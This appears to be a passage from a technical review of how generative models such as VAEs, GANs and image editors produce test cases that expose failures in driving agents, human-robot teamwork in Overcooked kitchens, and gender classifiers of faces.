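The agent consistently crashed on the worst track, which had many sharp, unexpected corners. It never crashed on the best track, which was simple and nearly rectangular.

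An average can hide a track like the worst one. If one track in a thousand scored 0.13 and the rest scored 0.87, the average would drop by less than 0.001. The crash rate of 11 per cent on random tracks is also ambiguous. It could mean that the agent had an 11 per cent chance of crashing on every track, or that it always crashed on 11 per cent of tracks and never on the rest. A developer would treat these problems differently, since the second points to a specific weakness. The search showed that at least some of the risk came from particular layouts, and it suggested sharp corners as the attribute to examine next.

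The search does not show how common the failure is, because a successful search would return the same track whether tracks this bad made up one in 1,000 of the script's output or one in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 tracks would miss them all 37 per cent of the time in the first case and 90 per cent of the time in the second. But if such a sample included none this bad, a tester could be about 95 per cent confident that they made up less than 0.3 per cent of the script's output. The rate may be different among the tracks the agent will meet in use.

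A low score also doesn't always mean that the agent did something wrong. In the gathering game, the search lowered the reward by spreading out the resources, which benefit from growing near one another. Any four agents would collect less on such a map. The drop from 0.61 to 0.05 therefore reflects both the harder map and the agents' shortcomings, and the reward alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

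One way to separate them is to compare agents on the same layout. *CLUTR* (Azad, Gur and colleagues, 2022) describes methods that search for high *regret*, the gap between the agent's reward and that of the best possible agent. The best possible agent is unknown, so a second trained agent stands in for it. If both agents score 0.05 on a barren map, the estimated regret is zero and the search moves on. If one scores 0.13 on a track and the other 0.80, the track is drivable and the first agent has a weakness. However, a search for regret will overlook failures that both agents share.

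### Training on the failures

Everett and colleagues also used the search to change how agents behave. They collected tracks on which the agent crashed more than half the time and trained new agents on those tracks alone. On random tracks, the crash rate fell from 0.11 to 0.04, but the new agents drove more slowly and earned 5 per cent less reward.

The reward already included the 300-point penalty for crashing, so the new agents were slightly worse by the game's scoring. The researchers preferred them because they thought safety mattered more than speed. This is reasonable for something like a self-driving car, but it implies that the original reward put too little weight on crashes. A developer could also try raising the penalty.

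In the gathering game, one agent had a beam that removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps. After ordinary training, this agent used the beam often, which left more resources for itself. The researchers then trained new agents only on maps where nobody had been hit during an entire episode, typically because walls kept the armed agent away from the others. On random maps, the measure of conflict fell from 0.51 to 0.05. Equality, measured as one minus the Gini coefficient of inequality, rose from 0.33 to 0.78, but the group collected less in total.

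According to the researchers, the armed agent used the beam less because it never learned to associate the beam with reward. Its restraint thus came from a lack of experience, and further training on open maps could well undo it.

Once developers train an agent on the tracks a search found, those tracks are no longer an independent test. The new agent might do well on them because it has learned to take sharp corners, or because it has memorised those particular tracks. CoinRun agents trained on few levels did much worse on new ones. Everett and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the improvement on random tracks. However, the crash rate of 0.04 is another average, so the new agent's worst track may be just as bad as the old agent's. Finding that track would require a new search against the new agent.

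If a developer trains on some of the tracks where a search found that the agent fails, and tests on the rest, many of the test tracks may be near-copies of training tracks, because CMA-ES concentrates on promising regions of the latent space. It would be safer to reserve all the tracks from a separate search for testing, after checking for overlap, or to test on tracks from another source. Azad and colleagues did the latter. They trained agents on tracks from a VAE and tested them on 20 tracks modelled on real Formula 1 circuits, which their track generator could not produce because it was limited to 12 control points.

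### What the VAE adds to a script

Everett and colleagues already had a script for making tracks, but training a VAE to imitate it provides a latent space that is easier to search. A script often builds each track from a random seed, and seeds 41 and 42 may produce completely different tracks, so a bad result for one seed is no guide to the next. In a VAE's latent space, nearby codes usually decode to similar layouts, so a search can improve on what it has found. The review *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* (2019) adds that representing content as a list of real numbers allows strong search methods such as CMA-ES, while graphs and other structures restrict the choice of method.

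Replacing each decoded track with its nearest match from the script kept broken tracks out, but it also meant that the script could have generated every track in the test. The VAE helped the researchers find tracks where the agent fails, without adding any new kind of track to the family. The replacement also makes the search space less smooth, because many nearby codes can lead to the same track, and then a small step can lead to a different one.

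A VAE may not be necessary if the pool of possible matches is small. With a pool of 10,000 tracks, a tester could run the agent eight times on each one, which would find the worst track in the pool and show how common bad tracks are. This would take 80,000 episodes, which is feasible in a simple game but not in a slow simulator.

Humeniuk and Khomh tested more directly whether a latent space helps. They generated roads to make a lane-keeping system leave its lane, and obstacles to make a drone fly too close to them. Each road was a list of 17 curvature values, which an evolutionary search could change directly. Searching a VAE's latent space instead found 3 to 4.6 times more failures than the baseline methods across the two tasks.

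Smoothness may not be the only reason. The VAE learned from 10,000 tests that an earlier search, which used less compute, had selected for difficulty. For roads, that search favoured sharp bends, so the decoder already tended to produce hard roads before the main search began. Humeniuk and Khomh intended this, and it is useful for finding failures, but it makes the result weaker evidence that a smooth space helps.

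Studies that train agents on generated levels also help to show when a VAE is worthwhile. In CLUTR, Azad and colleagues trained a VAE on a million random tracks. A teacher program then picked latent codes with high regret, and the agent trained on the decoded tracks. When both methods used the better of two regret measures, CLUTR's agents earned 82 per cent more reward on the Formula 1 tracks than agents trained with PAIRED, an earlier method whose teacher builds each task one parameter at a time. But they earned 14 per cent less than agents trained with Robust PLR, which generates tracks at random without a learned model and chooses which ones the agent should practise on. The methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the VAE, but it shows that agents can do well without one.

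A VAE has a clearer advantage when developers have examples of the tasks they care about but no script that makes only such tasks. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) created this situation in a gridworld where the agent sees only the cells next to it. Green moss tends to be near the goal and orange lava far from it, so a good agent follows the moss. The simulator often produces levels without this pattern when its settings are chosen at random.

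Garcin and colleagues trained a VAE on 512 levels that had the pattern. They made new levels by blending the codes of two existing ones, and kept only levels that the agent had solved at least once. On unseen levels, agents trained on both the original and new levels earned 1.2 times as much reward as agents trained with the next best method. On levels with nine times the area, they solved three times as many.

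The VAE explains only part of the improvement. A version that replaced it with small edits to existing levels came second in every test. Both versions mixed the new levels with the original 512, which kept training close to the intended task. Randomly generated tests can also drift from the intended task. If many of the levels have moss leading away from the goal, an agent that follows moss will get a low score even though it learned the intended rule.

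### Newer generators and cheaper searches

*From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) describes a training method that identifies the features of environments where a navigation agent fails and builds new training environments based on them. *Scenario Dreamer* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate driving scenes for both training and testing. Its environments proved harder for driving agents than existing ones made without a generative model.

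*Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) trains a VAE on data from human crashes, so its test scenarios do not depend on a programmer's idea of a dangerous situation. In one-way traffic, the latent codes separated different collision states better than the raw data did. When the researchers clustered the latent codes, 99 per cent of cases matched the main type in their cluster, compared with 58 per cent when they clustered the raw data.

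*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of tracks run in the simulator by first predicting what would happen on each one. It uses a *world model*, a generator that predicts the next observation from the current one and the actions taken, trained on the log of the agent's own training. Given the description of a new track, the model generates several episodes and estimates the chance of failure. The simulator then runs only the tracks with the highest estimates.

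In a driving task, the best version of the world model found an average of 12.2 new failures among 50 tracks, compared with 6.8 for the best competing method of the same type. The agent failed on 12.8 per cent of the logged tracks that the researchers ran again, so 50 random tracks would be expected to produce about six failures. The world model therefore found roughly twice as many failures as expected from random testing, while the competing method found only slightly more.

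Those reruns also showed that test results can go out of date as an agent trains. The log recorded failures from throughout training. With the finished agent, the outcome changed on 10 per cent of the tracks, some from failure to success and others from success to failure.

Xu and colleagues counted a failure as new only if its track did not match one already recorded as a failure, because some search methods start from known failures and could otherwise score well by finding them again. A track that differed only slightly from a known one would still pass this check, so the researchers also grouped the failures by how the car drifted from the centre of the road and counted how many groups each method reached.

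## Kitchens generated by a GAN to test human-robot teamwork

A search for the worst case can return many versions of the same failure, so a tester who wants to see the range of a system's behaviour needs a search that collects different kinds of cases. In *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021) ran such a search in Overcooked, a video game about cooking in a shared kitchen, to learn how a kitchen's layout affects teamwork between a person and a robot when the robot's algorithm stays the same.

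### Mario levels from a GAN

Their method builds on earlier work with Super Mario Bros. In *Evolving Mario Levels in the Latent Space of a Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Network*, Volz, Schrum and colleagues (2018) trained a GAN on a single level of the game. They slid a window 28 tiles wide and 14 high along the level, one tile at a time, to get 173 overlapping training images. The trained generator turned 32 random numbers into a new screen-sized section of a level.

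The researchers then searched the latent space with CMA-ES, the method from the racetrack study. To score a level, they had a strong Mario-playing program attempt it. If the program got stuck, the score was the fraction of the level it had covered. If it finished, the score was 1 plus the number of jumps it had made, a rough measure of difficulty. The search found playable levels with many jumps, but also some that the program could not finish. Volz and colleagues suggest that levels with many jumps and impossible levels are close together in the latent space.

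Some of the levels also had broken pipes, which matter less. *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* explains that smudged contours make a face look slightly off, but an impossibly long jump makes a level worthless. The review adds that GANs mostly learn local patterns, while a level may work only if its distant parts fit together or it has the right number of some object.

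In *Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2020) trained a GAN on 50 hand-made levels of a simplified *Legend of Zelda*, in which the player has to collect a key and reach a door. Only 24.3 per cent of the GAN's levels were playable, mainly because the others had the wrong number of players, keys or doors. A discriminator may not learn to reject a level with two keys, because it looks much like a level with one.

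Only 12.9 per cent of the GAN's levels were both playable and distinct from one another, so Zhang and colleagues repaired the bad levels rather than discarding them. All the repaired levels met the rules for playability, and 85.1 per cent were distinct.

### Repairing a kitchen

Fontaine and colleagues adapted this repair method to Overcooked. In their version of the game, two agents have 100 time steps to deliver two soups. For each soup, they carry three onions to a pot one at a time, wait ten steps, put the soup on a dish and take it to a serving counter.

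The researchers recreated 77 levels from the two commercial Overcooked games and mirrored them to get 308 training kitchens. Their GAN turns a latent code of 32 numbers into a 15-by-10 grid of tiles. Each tile holds the human, the robot, floor, a countertop or one of four kinds of station: an onion dispenser, a dish dispenser, a pot or a serving counter. Most of the GAN's raw kitchens could not be solved. Some had no pot, for example, and others had a station the agents could not reach.

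The repair step is a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For every tile and every type of object, a variable is 1 if the tile holds that object and 0 if it doesn't. The constraints are:

- Each tile holds exactly one type of object.
- There is one human and one robot.
- There are one or two of each kind of station, and at most six stations in total.
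- Countertops or stations fill the border, so the agents cannot leave.
- The human can reach the robot, every floor tile and every station.

To express the last constraint, the researchers treat walking as a flow. The human's tile supplies the flow, and each tile that the human must reach absorbs one unit. Flow from tile u to a neighbouring tile v must satisfy

f(u,v) + 150·b(u) ≤ 150

where f(u,v) is the amount of flow, 150 is the number of tiles, and b(u) is 1 if u holds a countertop or station and 0 otherwise. No flow can leave a blocked tile, because f(u,v) must then be 0. Flow can still enter it, so the human can reach a pot but cannot walk through it. If every tile that needs a unit gets one, there is a path to each of them.

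Many kitchens satisfy these constraints, and the program picks the one it can reach from the GAN's kitchen with the lowest total edit penalty. Moving an object by one tile has a penalty of 1, and deleting an object has a penalty of 20. Adding an object has no penalty, because something else has to be moved or deleted to make room for it. These penalties favour small shifts that preserve the layout.

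The constraints guarantee that both agents can reach everything, except when the floor is a single line of tiles, where one agent can block the other from a station. Fontaine and colleagues note this exception but say that the constraint was sufficient in practice for large kitchens. The constraints also do not guarantee that a team can finish within 100 steps.

### Filling an archive

A *quality-diversity* search looks for many good solutions that differ in ways the user has chosen. A simple version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user picks a few measures of behaviour and divides their ranges into cells, which form a grid called the *archive*. The search starts with random solutions. It then repeatedly picks a stored solution, changes it slightly and tests the result. The new solution goes into the cell that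 matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a solution with a lower score.

Filling the grid through random changes can be slow. Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space*, proposed CMA-ME, which replaces the random changes with several modified CMA-ES searches called *emitters*. Each emitter samples a batch of solutions and ranks those that filled an empty cell above those that improved on the solution already in a cell. It then shifts its sampling towards the highest-ranked solutions. If a batch doesn't change the grid, the emitter restarts from a random stored solution.

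*Illuminating Mario Scenes in the Latent Space of a Generative Adversarial Network* (Fontaine, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared these methods on Mario levels, with 10,000 tests per run. One archive sorted levels by the number of enemies and the number of objects high above the ground. CMA-ME filled 21.5 per cent of the archive's cells, MAP-Elites 19.4 per cent, random sampling 11.1 per cent and CMA-ES 8 per cent.

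Another archive sorted levels by what the playing program did, such as collecting a coin or stomping on an enemy. Every method filled less than 10 per cent of the cells in this archive, and CMA-ME did only slightly better than random sampling. The program's designers built it to reach the right-hand edge as fast as possible, so it made no use of most of what a level offered. Empty cells in an archive of behaviour can therefore be due to the agent as well as the generator.

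### One kitchen from start to finish

Suppose the GAN decodes a latent code into a kitchen with two robots and no pot. The only serving counter is behind a countertop, where nobody can reach it. The repair has to delete one robot, which adds a penalty of 20. It can put the missing pot on that robot's tile with no further penalty, as long as the pot doesn't block the way. It can then swap the serving counter with the countertop in front of it. Each moves one tile, so the swap adds 2, and the total penalty is 22.

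The simulator now runs a human and a robot in the repaired kitchen. Suppose the archive has three measures, which are the numbers of onions, dishes and orders the robot handles minus the numbers the human handles. If the robot carries five onions and the human carries one, and each carries one dish and delivers one soup, the kitchen belongs in the cell (4, 0, 0).

The team delivers its first soup at step 40 and its second at step 70. The score, 23,060, combines the number of orders (2) with the steps left after the second delivery (30) and after the first (60). If the cell already holds a kitchen that scored 22,555, the new one replaces it. The emitter then ranks this code by its gain of 505 against others in its batch that improved an occupied cell.

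### Failures of the robot and of the simulated human

In one experiment, the two agents followed a joint plan computed in advance. They shared the work evenly when both had easy access to the stations, but when the stations lined a narrow corridor, the best plan could leave all the work to the agent inside the corridor.

In the other experiments, the robot watched the human's movements and estimated what the human was trying to do. The simulated human followed fixed rules, always choosing the most urgent task without considering the robot. If the two got stuck, the simulator made both move at random until they were free. Because of this randomness, the researchers ran the simulation 50 times for each kitchen and took the median.

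To look for failures, they searched for kitchens where a second version of the robot, which always knew the human's current task, outperformed the original by the widest margin. They used this gap, which is much like the regret measure for racetracks, so that the search would not simply place the stations far apart.

In one kitchen the search found, the simulated human picked up an onion just as the robot filled the pot by adding the third onion. The human's rules did not cover this case, so the human went to the pot anyway and waited there, blocking the robot. The team failed because of this flaw in the rules, which the simulated human's designers had missed.

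In another kitchen, the two agents got stuck in a narrow corridor beside an onion dispenser because the robot mistook a random move for evidence of a goal. The simulator had randomly moved the human a step towards the dispenser, and the robot inferred that the human wanted an onion. It therefore did not back out, although the human needed to get past it to fetch a dish.

### Adding noise to the human

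These results depend on one set of rules for the human. Fontaine and colleagues tested this by making the human take a random action some of the time and measuring where each kitchen now belonged in the archive. The table shows the rank correlation between old and new positions in the first archive they tested, where the search had maximised team performance. A value of 1 means the kitchens kept the same order.

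| Chance of a random action at each step | Difference in onions | Difference in dishes | Difference in orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 5% | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

The values in the first row are below 1 because of the random moves that free stuck agents. The difference in onions was the most stable measure. In the most extreme kitchens, one agent consistently blocked the other's path to the onions, and a few random steps did not change that. The difference in orders was much less stable. When the human acted randomly one step in five, a kitchen's original position on that measure was a poor predictor of who would deliver the soups.

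### Twenty-seven human players

Real people neither follow the simulated human's rules nor act at random, so the researchers recruited 27 people to play with the robot online. Each played in 12 kitchens from the archives: three where the simulation predicted an even split of work, three with an uneven split, three with high *fluency* (smooth coordination) and three with low fluency.

Several predictions held. Differences in onions and orders were significantly larger in kitchens predicted to have an uneven split, though differences in dishes were not. *Concurrent motion*, the share of time both agents were active, was significantly higher in kitchens predicted to have high fluency.

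The time the two agents spent stuck did not differ significantly, because people quickly gave way to the robot. Both failures described above involve a simulated human in the robot's way, so they may be less common with real partners. The researchers also chose the 12 kitchens to contrast with one another. The study supports the broad contrasts between types of kitchen, but it is weaker evidence that an archive can predict what will happen in a typical kitchen.

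The players noticed problems that the archives did not measure. Some said the robot blocked them, and one complained that it could not pass items by leaving them on a counter. The researchers had left this ability out so that the robot could plan in real time.

### What the GAN contributes

The repair step can produce solvable kitchens without a GAN. In the Zelda study, Zhang and colleagues also repaired levels made of randomly chosen tiles, and every result was playable and distinct. The GAN contributed a style closer to that of human designers, who tend to put the key far from the door. The path between them averaged 12.5 tiles in human-designed levels, 8.6 in repaired GAN levels and 7.8 in repaired random ones, so by this measure the GAN closed only about a sixth of the gap between random and human levels.

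Fontaine and colleagues also tried searching Overcooked's tiles directly, without the GAN. They used MAP-Elites because CMA-ME needs continuous numbers. Each step replaced 20 random tiles in a stored kitchen and repaired the result. The two example kitchens they show have empty rooms and lack the partial symmetry of human designs. This favors the GAN if the tests should resemble kitchens that people make, but the comparison is based only on appearance and does not show that the GAN reveals more failures of teamwork.

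In one pair of runs with 10,000 tests each, CMA-ME filled 624 cells and random sampling from the GAN filled 563. The advantage was significant over five runs of each method, but much smaller than in Mario. CMA-ME was most useful for finding unusual kitchens, such as those with narrow corridors that lead to dead ends.

### What people had to specify

People still had to supply the example kitchens, the rules for the simulated human, the score, the constraints and the measures of behaviour. Fontaine and colleagues list the need to supply the last two as a limitation and suggest automating part of the work of specifying constraints.

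These choices limit what the tests can reveal. The repair step requires that both agents can reach every station, which excludes kitchens where a wall separates them and they have to pass ingredients across it. Those kitchens are solvable and would have exposed the robot's inability to pass items. The measures can also hide problems, because when two kitchens lead to the same split of work, the archive keeps only the one with the higher score, even if the other reveals a different problem.

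### Later generators

Later projects have used quality-diversity search without a learned generator. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park, 2025) describes each terrain as the sum of eight smooth bumps or hollows. Each bump or hollow has eight settings, such as width and height, so the search works directly on 64 numbers. The archive sorts terrains by the mix of problems they cause, including stumbles, hard footfalls and steering errors.

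The search produced 930 terrains for a simulated two-legged robot and 1,129 for a four-legged one. It revealed that the two-legged robot consistently turned to one side on a narrow platform, but only at a particular width. A tester with a few hand-made terrains could easily have missed this.

The method does not repair the terrains it generates, and Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues acknowledge that some may be impossible to cross. After further training that included generated terrains, the two-legged robot succeeded in 95.7 per cent of runs on generated terrains it had not trained on. However, a run counted as a success if the robot's body did not hit anything, so a robot stuck in front of an obstacle could also succeed.

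Newer Overcooked tests also don't use a GAN. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that takes the walls of five standard kitchens and places the essential objects where agents can reach them. It can make up to 1.16 × 10^17 solvable kitchens. Agents trained by two established methods on a single kitchen scored zero on all 100 new ones. *MEAL* (2025) has a script for making solvable kitchens and a formula that estimates the most soups a team could deliver in each. The estimate helps to distinguish a poor team from a kitchen that limits how many soups any team can deliver.

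Jiao, Regmi and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents build the 20 kitchens in *DuoCook* based on levels from the commercial games, then corrected the kitchens by hand. In three of them, the players are separated and have to pass items across counters. A vision-language model controls both players. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 35 per cent of orders.

To check that the kitchens were solvable, Jiao and colleagues ran a simple scripted player that knew where everything was. It delivered at least one order in 14 kitchens, and at least one of the models did so in each of the other six. Every kitchen therefore allows at least one delivery. Each run had four orders, but no player completed all four in any kitchen, so these runs don't show whether a perfect score is possible.

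## Faces generated by a GAN to differ in one attribute

The Overcooked kitchens differed in many ways at once, so a low score in one kitchen did not show which feature of the layout caused it. To find the cause of a failure, a tester needs cases that differ in only one attribute. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) used a GAN to make such cases for programs that classify faces by gender.

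The GAN-generated faces were a follow-up to the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a collection of portraits from the websites of six national parliaments in Scandinavia and Africa. An earlier study had used the benchmark to test three commercial gender classifiers, which made significantly more errors on dark-skinned women than on any other group. Skin colour appeared to affect the classifiers, but the portraits also differed in other ways. For example, almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair, so either skin colour or hair length could explain the errors.

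### Directions in latent space

The researchers used StyleGAN2, an existing GAN trained on photographs of faces from Flickr. They generated 5,000 random faces and paid online workers to rate them for attributes such as age, skin colour and hair length. For each attribute, they then fitted a linear model that predicts the rating from the latent code:

score = n · z + b

Here z is the latent code, n is a list of weights with one for each number in the code, and b is a constant. The weights also define a direction in latent space. If n holds the weights for hair length, adding a multiple of n to the code should lengthen the hair.

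Changing a face's code to alter one attribute may change other attributes too. Suppose a code has only two numbers, and the weights are (1, 0) for hair length and (0.6, 0.8) for how feminine the face looks. Adding (1, 0) to the code raises the hair score by 1, but it also raises the femininity score by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) instead raises the hair score by 1 and leaves the femininity score unchanged, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. This adjustment is called *orthogonalization*. It removed a side effect in the generated faces, which had looked more masculine when their hair was shortened. The adjusted step is longer, 1.25 units instead of 1, and it grows as the two directions get closer together, so when attributes are strongly related, the step can move the code far from those of typical faces.

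A *transect* is a matched set of faces made by moving along one or more of these directions. For each transect, the researchers took a random code and moved it to a point where the scores for skin colour, hair length and gender were all neutral. From there they moved it towards each combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and a male or female appearance. This gave eight faces that were meant to be alike in every other way. They made 1,000 transects, or 8,000 faces.

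Some faces did not come out as intended. In one transect, people saw a man where the researchers had aimed for a woman. Five workers therefore rated each face on eight scales, seven for attributes and one for how fake the image looked. Including ratings of the 5,000 initial faces, the total was 520,000, collected in about ten hours. These ratings, rather than the intended settings, served as the correct answers. Generated faces don't belong to real people, so "gender" here means perceived gender.

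The researchers dropped faces that looked fake or were ambiguous in gender, skin colour or hair length, which left 5,713. They also dropped children and teenagers, since parliaments have none, which left 5,335.

### Two tests, two explanations

Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two classifiers, one on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, and one on FairFace, which was designed to be more balanced. On the parliamentary portraits, both did much worse with dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had.

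On the generated faces, both again made more errors on women than on men, and more on women with short hair than on women with longer hair. But when gender and hair length stayed the same, changing the skin tone had no consistent effect. The researchers also fitted a logistic regression to estimate how each attribute changes the odds of an error when the others are held constant. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant effects, while skin tone had a negligible effect.

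A developer who had only the portraits might add more dark-skinned women to the training data. The results on the generated faces suggest instead adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour, along with more children and teenagers.

The researchers did not run the commercial systems on the generated faces, so the study does not show why those systems failed. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extended the method to programs that judge whether two pictures show the same person, and did find that race mattered. In tests using 48,000 pairs of generated faces and 555,000 human annotations, three such programs were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on white ones.

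### Why matched faces can show a cause

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 20 per cent of women with short hair and 4 per cent of women with long hair, whatever their skin colour. In one collection of photographs, 75 per cent of the dark-skinned women and 25 per cent of the light-skinned women have short hair. The classifier will misclassify 16 per cent of the dark-skinned women and 8 per cent of the light-skinned women, even though skin colour has no effect on its output. If a tester instead changes the skin colour of each face but not the hair, the error rate stays the same.

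The tester could also compare photographs of women with the same hair length. This requires enough photographs in every group, and the parliamentary portraits include very few light-skinned women with short hair. It also doesn't control for attributes that nobody recorded, whereas matched faces share every attribute the generator left unchanged.

The photographs still measure something different, which is the error rate each group in the population faces. In the example, dark-skinned women in that population face twice the error rate, and this harms them just as much even though the cause is hair length.

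A classifier can also pass a matched test and still treat groups unequally. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested blond-hair classifiers on pairs of images, each a photograph and a copy edited to change the person's apparent sex. With one training method, the share of pairs whose two images received different answers fell from 10.3 to 2.5 per cent, but the largest gap in error rates between the sexes on ordinary photographs rose from 47.1 to 51.0 percentage points. Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which are correlated with sex but are supposed to stay the same in the edited copy.

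### When longer hair brings a beard

The causal argument depends on the generator changing only the intended attribute. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that lengthening a man's hair often also gave him a beard, even after orthogonalization. They suggest that long-haired men in the training photographs tended to have beards. This entanglement can hide a real effect. If long hair made a classifier more likely to mistake men for women and a beard made it less likely, the two effects could cancel out. The researchers think this is probably why longer hair did not increase errors on men.

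Because the workers had rated facial hair, it could be included in the regression to try to separate its effect from that of hair length. This works only if the model includes all relevant attributes, describes their effects reasonably well, and leaves out anything the attribute of interest influences. Short hair increased errors on women but made little difference for men, so the effects were not additive, and an average effect of hair length would depend on the proportion of women in the test.

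Earrings are a harder problem because the generator tended to add them when the researchers changed a dark-skinned man's face into a dark-skinned woman's, and nobody had rated the faces for earrings. A classifier could use earrings to identify a face as a woman's, which would make it seem more accurate on dark-skinned women than it is. The finding that skin colour hardly mattered is therefore less certain than the number of ratings might suggest.

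### Why unlabelled images are not enough

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that a generator trained on unlabelled data, with no human ratings, is not guaranteed to learn a separate control for each attribute without further assumptions about both the model and the data.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a generator takes two independent random numbers, a and b, each from a standard bell curve. The number a controls hair length and b controls age. Now define

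u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

These are also independent random numbers from a standard bell curve. A different generator could take u and v, work out a and b from them, and draw the same face. Both generators produce the same faces equally often, so you can't tell which one is right from unlabelled photographs, however many you have. But in the second generator, changing u alone changes both hair length and age. Locatello and colleagues prove that such alternatives exist whenever the latent code has two or more independent parts, even if those parts don't follow bell curves.

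Despite the theorem, a model can still separate attributes if its design happens to suit the data. To see how often this happens, the researchers trained more than 12,000 models using six variants of the VAE on seven sets of simple images. The choice of variant explained 37 per cent of the variation in how well the models separated attributes. The variant and the strength of the training penalty together explained 59 per cent, and the rest was due to the random seed. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

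Ratings of hair length can be used to find the direction in latent space that goes with longer hair, but they do not remove correlations from the data. If nearly all the long-haired faces in the rated sample are women's, moving along the fitted direction may also make a face look more feminine. A second round of ratings on the finished faces can detect this, but only for attributes on the rating form.

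### A smile detector and the makeup problem

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, tested a classifier that detects smiles. They used CelebA's existing labels instead of asking people to rate generated faces, so they needed an encoder to estimate a latent code for each photograph. For each attribute, they took the codes of 800 photographs that had it and 800 that did not, trained a linear classifier on most of these codes to tell the two groups apart, and used the direction that separated them.

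Their main measure is

S = E[f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))]

where G is the generator, d is the attribute's direction, f is the classifier's score for smiling, from 0 to 1, and E is the average over many codes. Changing the hair or makeup should not change whether a person is smiling, so the test needs no right answer for the individual faces. An average can hide changes in opposite directions, though. If the score rises by 0.3 for half the faces and falls by 0.3 for the other half, S is zero. The researchers therefore also counted how often the answer flipped each way.

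On real photographs, the classifier wrongly reported a smile for 19.0 per cent of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup and 12.3 per cent of those without it. Celebrities who wear heavy makeup differ from others in many ways, so this gap does not show that makeup is the cause. When Denton and colleagues moved generated faces along the makeup direction, the classifier changed its answer for some of them, although their mouths looked almost the same. The classifier must therefore respond to something other than the mouth, but this may not be makeup, because the move sometimes also changed the hair or added or removed a beard.

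The check that the mouths stayed the same was also weaker than the transect study's. The researchers inspected the images themselves and left a large test with human raters to later work. They chose not to vary gender, partly because a direction fitted to CelebA's male label would change many features correlated with that label.

*Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) used 18,000 GAN faces to study how strongly CLIP associates faces with words such as "friendly". Each of 100 starting faces has six versions that differ in race and gender, and each version is varied in age, smile, lighting and pose. These images had more human checks, with nine people rating each attribute in each image. Smiling affected CLIP's associations more than age did, so a test of bias could mislead if one group smiles more in its photographs. The ratings did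 not cover brightness, and Hausladen and colleagues still found small differences in it between the race and gender groups.

### Editing real photographs

Testers can now edit a real photograph by describing the change they want to an image editor. Confounded photographs are still a problem when testing newer systems. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) could predict a person's gender with 71 to 81 per cent accuracy from only a list of the objects in the picture. In one case, slightly blurring the background changed a model's measured gender bias by 166 per cent. They used simple operations such as blurring because generative editors might introduce their own biases.

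For *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the image editor Nano Banana Pro to make ten versions of each of 48 photographs, varying race and gender. When they paired the faces with the same biographies and asked vision-language models to recommend salaries, the recommendations varied with the face. The size and direction of the differences depended on the model and the occupation.

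The edits were mostly confined to the face, with an average pixel difference of 0.141 inside it and 0.022 outside. This comparison cannot detect unintended changes within the face, such as a person looking older, so Chen and colleagues checked expressions separately. According to a vision-language model, 12.1 per cent of the images had a different expression from the most common one among versions of the same photograph. Excluding these images hardly changed which groups the models chose when asked whom they would feel more comfortable approaching. The researchers nevertheless describe their results as disparities under this editing procedure and do not claim to have strictly isolated the causes.

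*Causal-Adapter* (2025) uses the term *minimality* for leaving the other attributes nearly unchanged. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) measured something similar on about a million images. They gave six editing models series of four instructions about hair, accessories and pose, and counted the unrequested changes. The table gives the number per 100 instructions on two sets of celebrity photographs.

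| Editor | CelebA | CelebSET |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 13.8 | 19.3 |
| Bagel-Edit | 15.7 | 20.6 |
| Kontext-Pro | 17.8 | 20.9 |
| Qwen-Edit | 21.6 | 27.9 |
| Flux-Dev | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| SeedEdit 3.0 | not tested | 17.8 |

Several editors often made the hair brown or straight when the only requested change was a bob cut. Some of the counted changes will be labelling errors, because the model that labelled each face's features agreed with human annotators only about 80 per cent of the time.

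Unrequested changes were more common on older faces and on the faces of dark-skinned men. This could mislead a tester who compares groups, because if an editor alters more of the face for one group, a classifier's answers may change more often for that group even if the classifier treats everyone alike.

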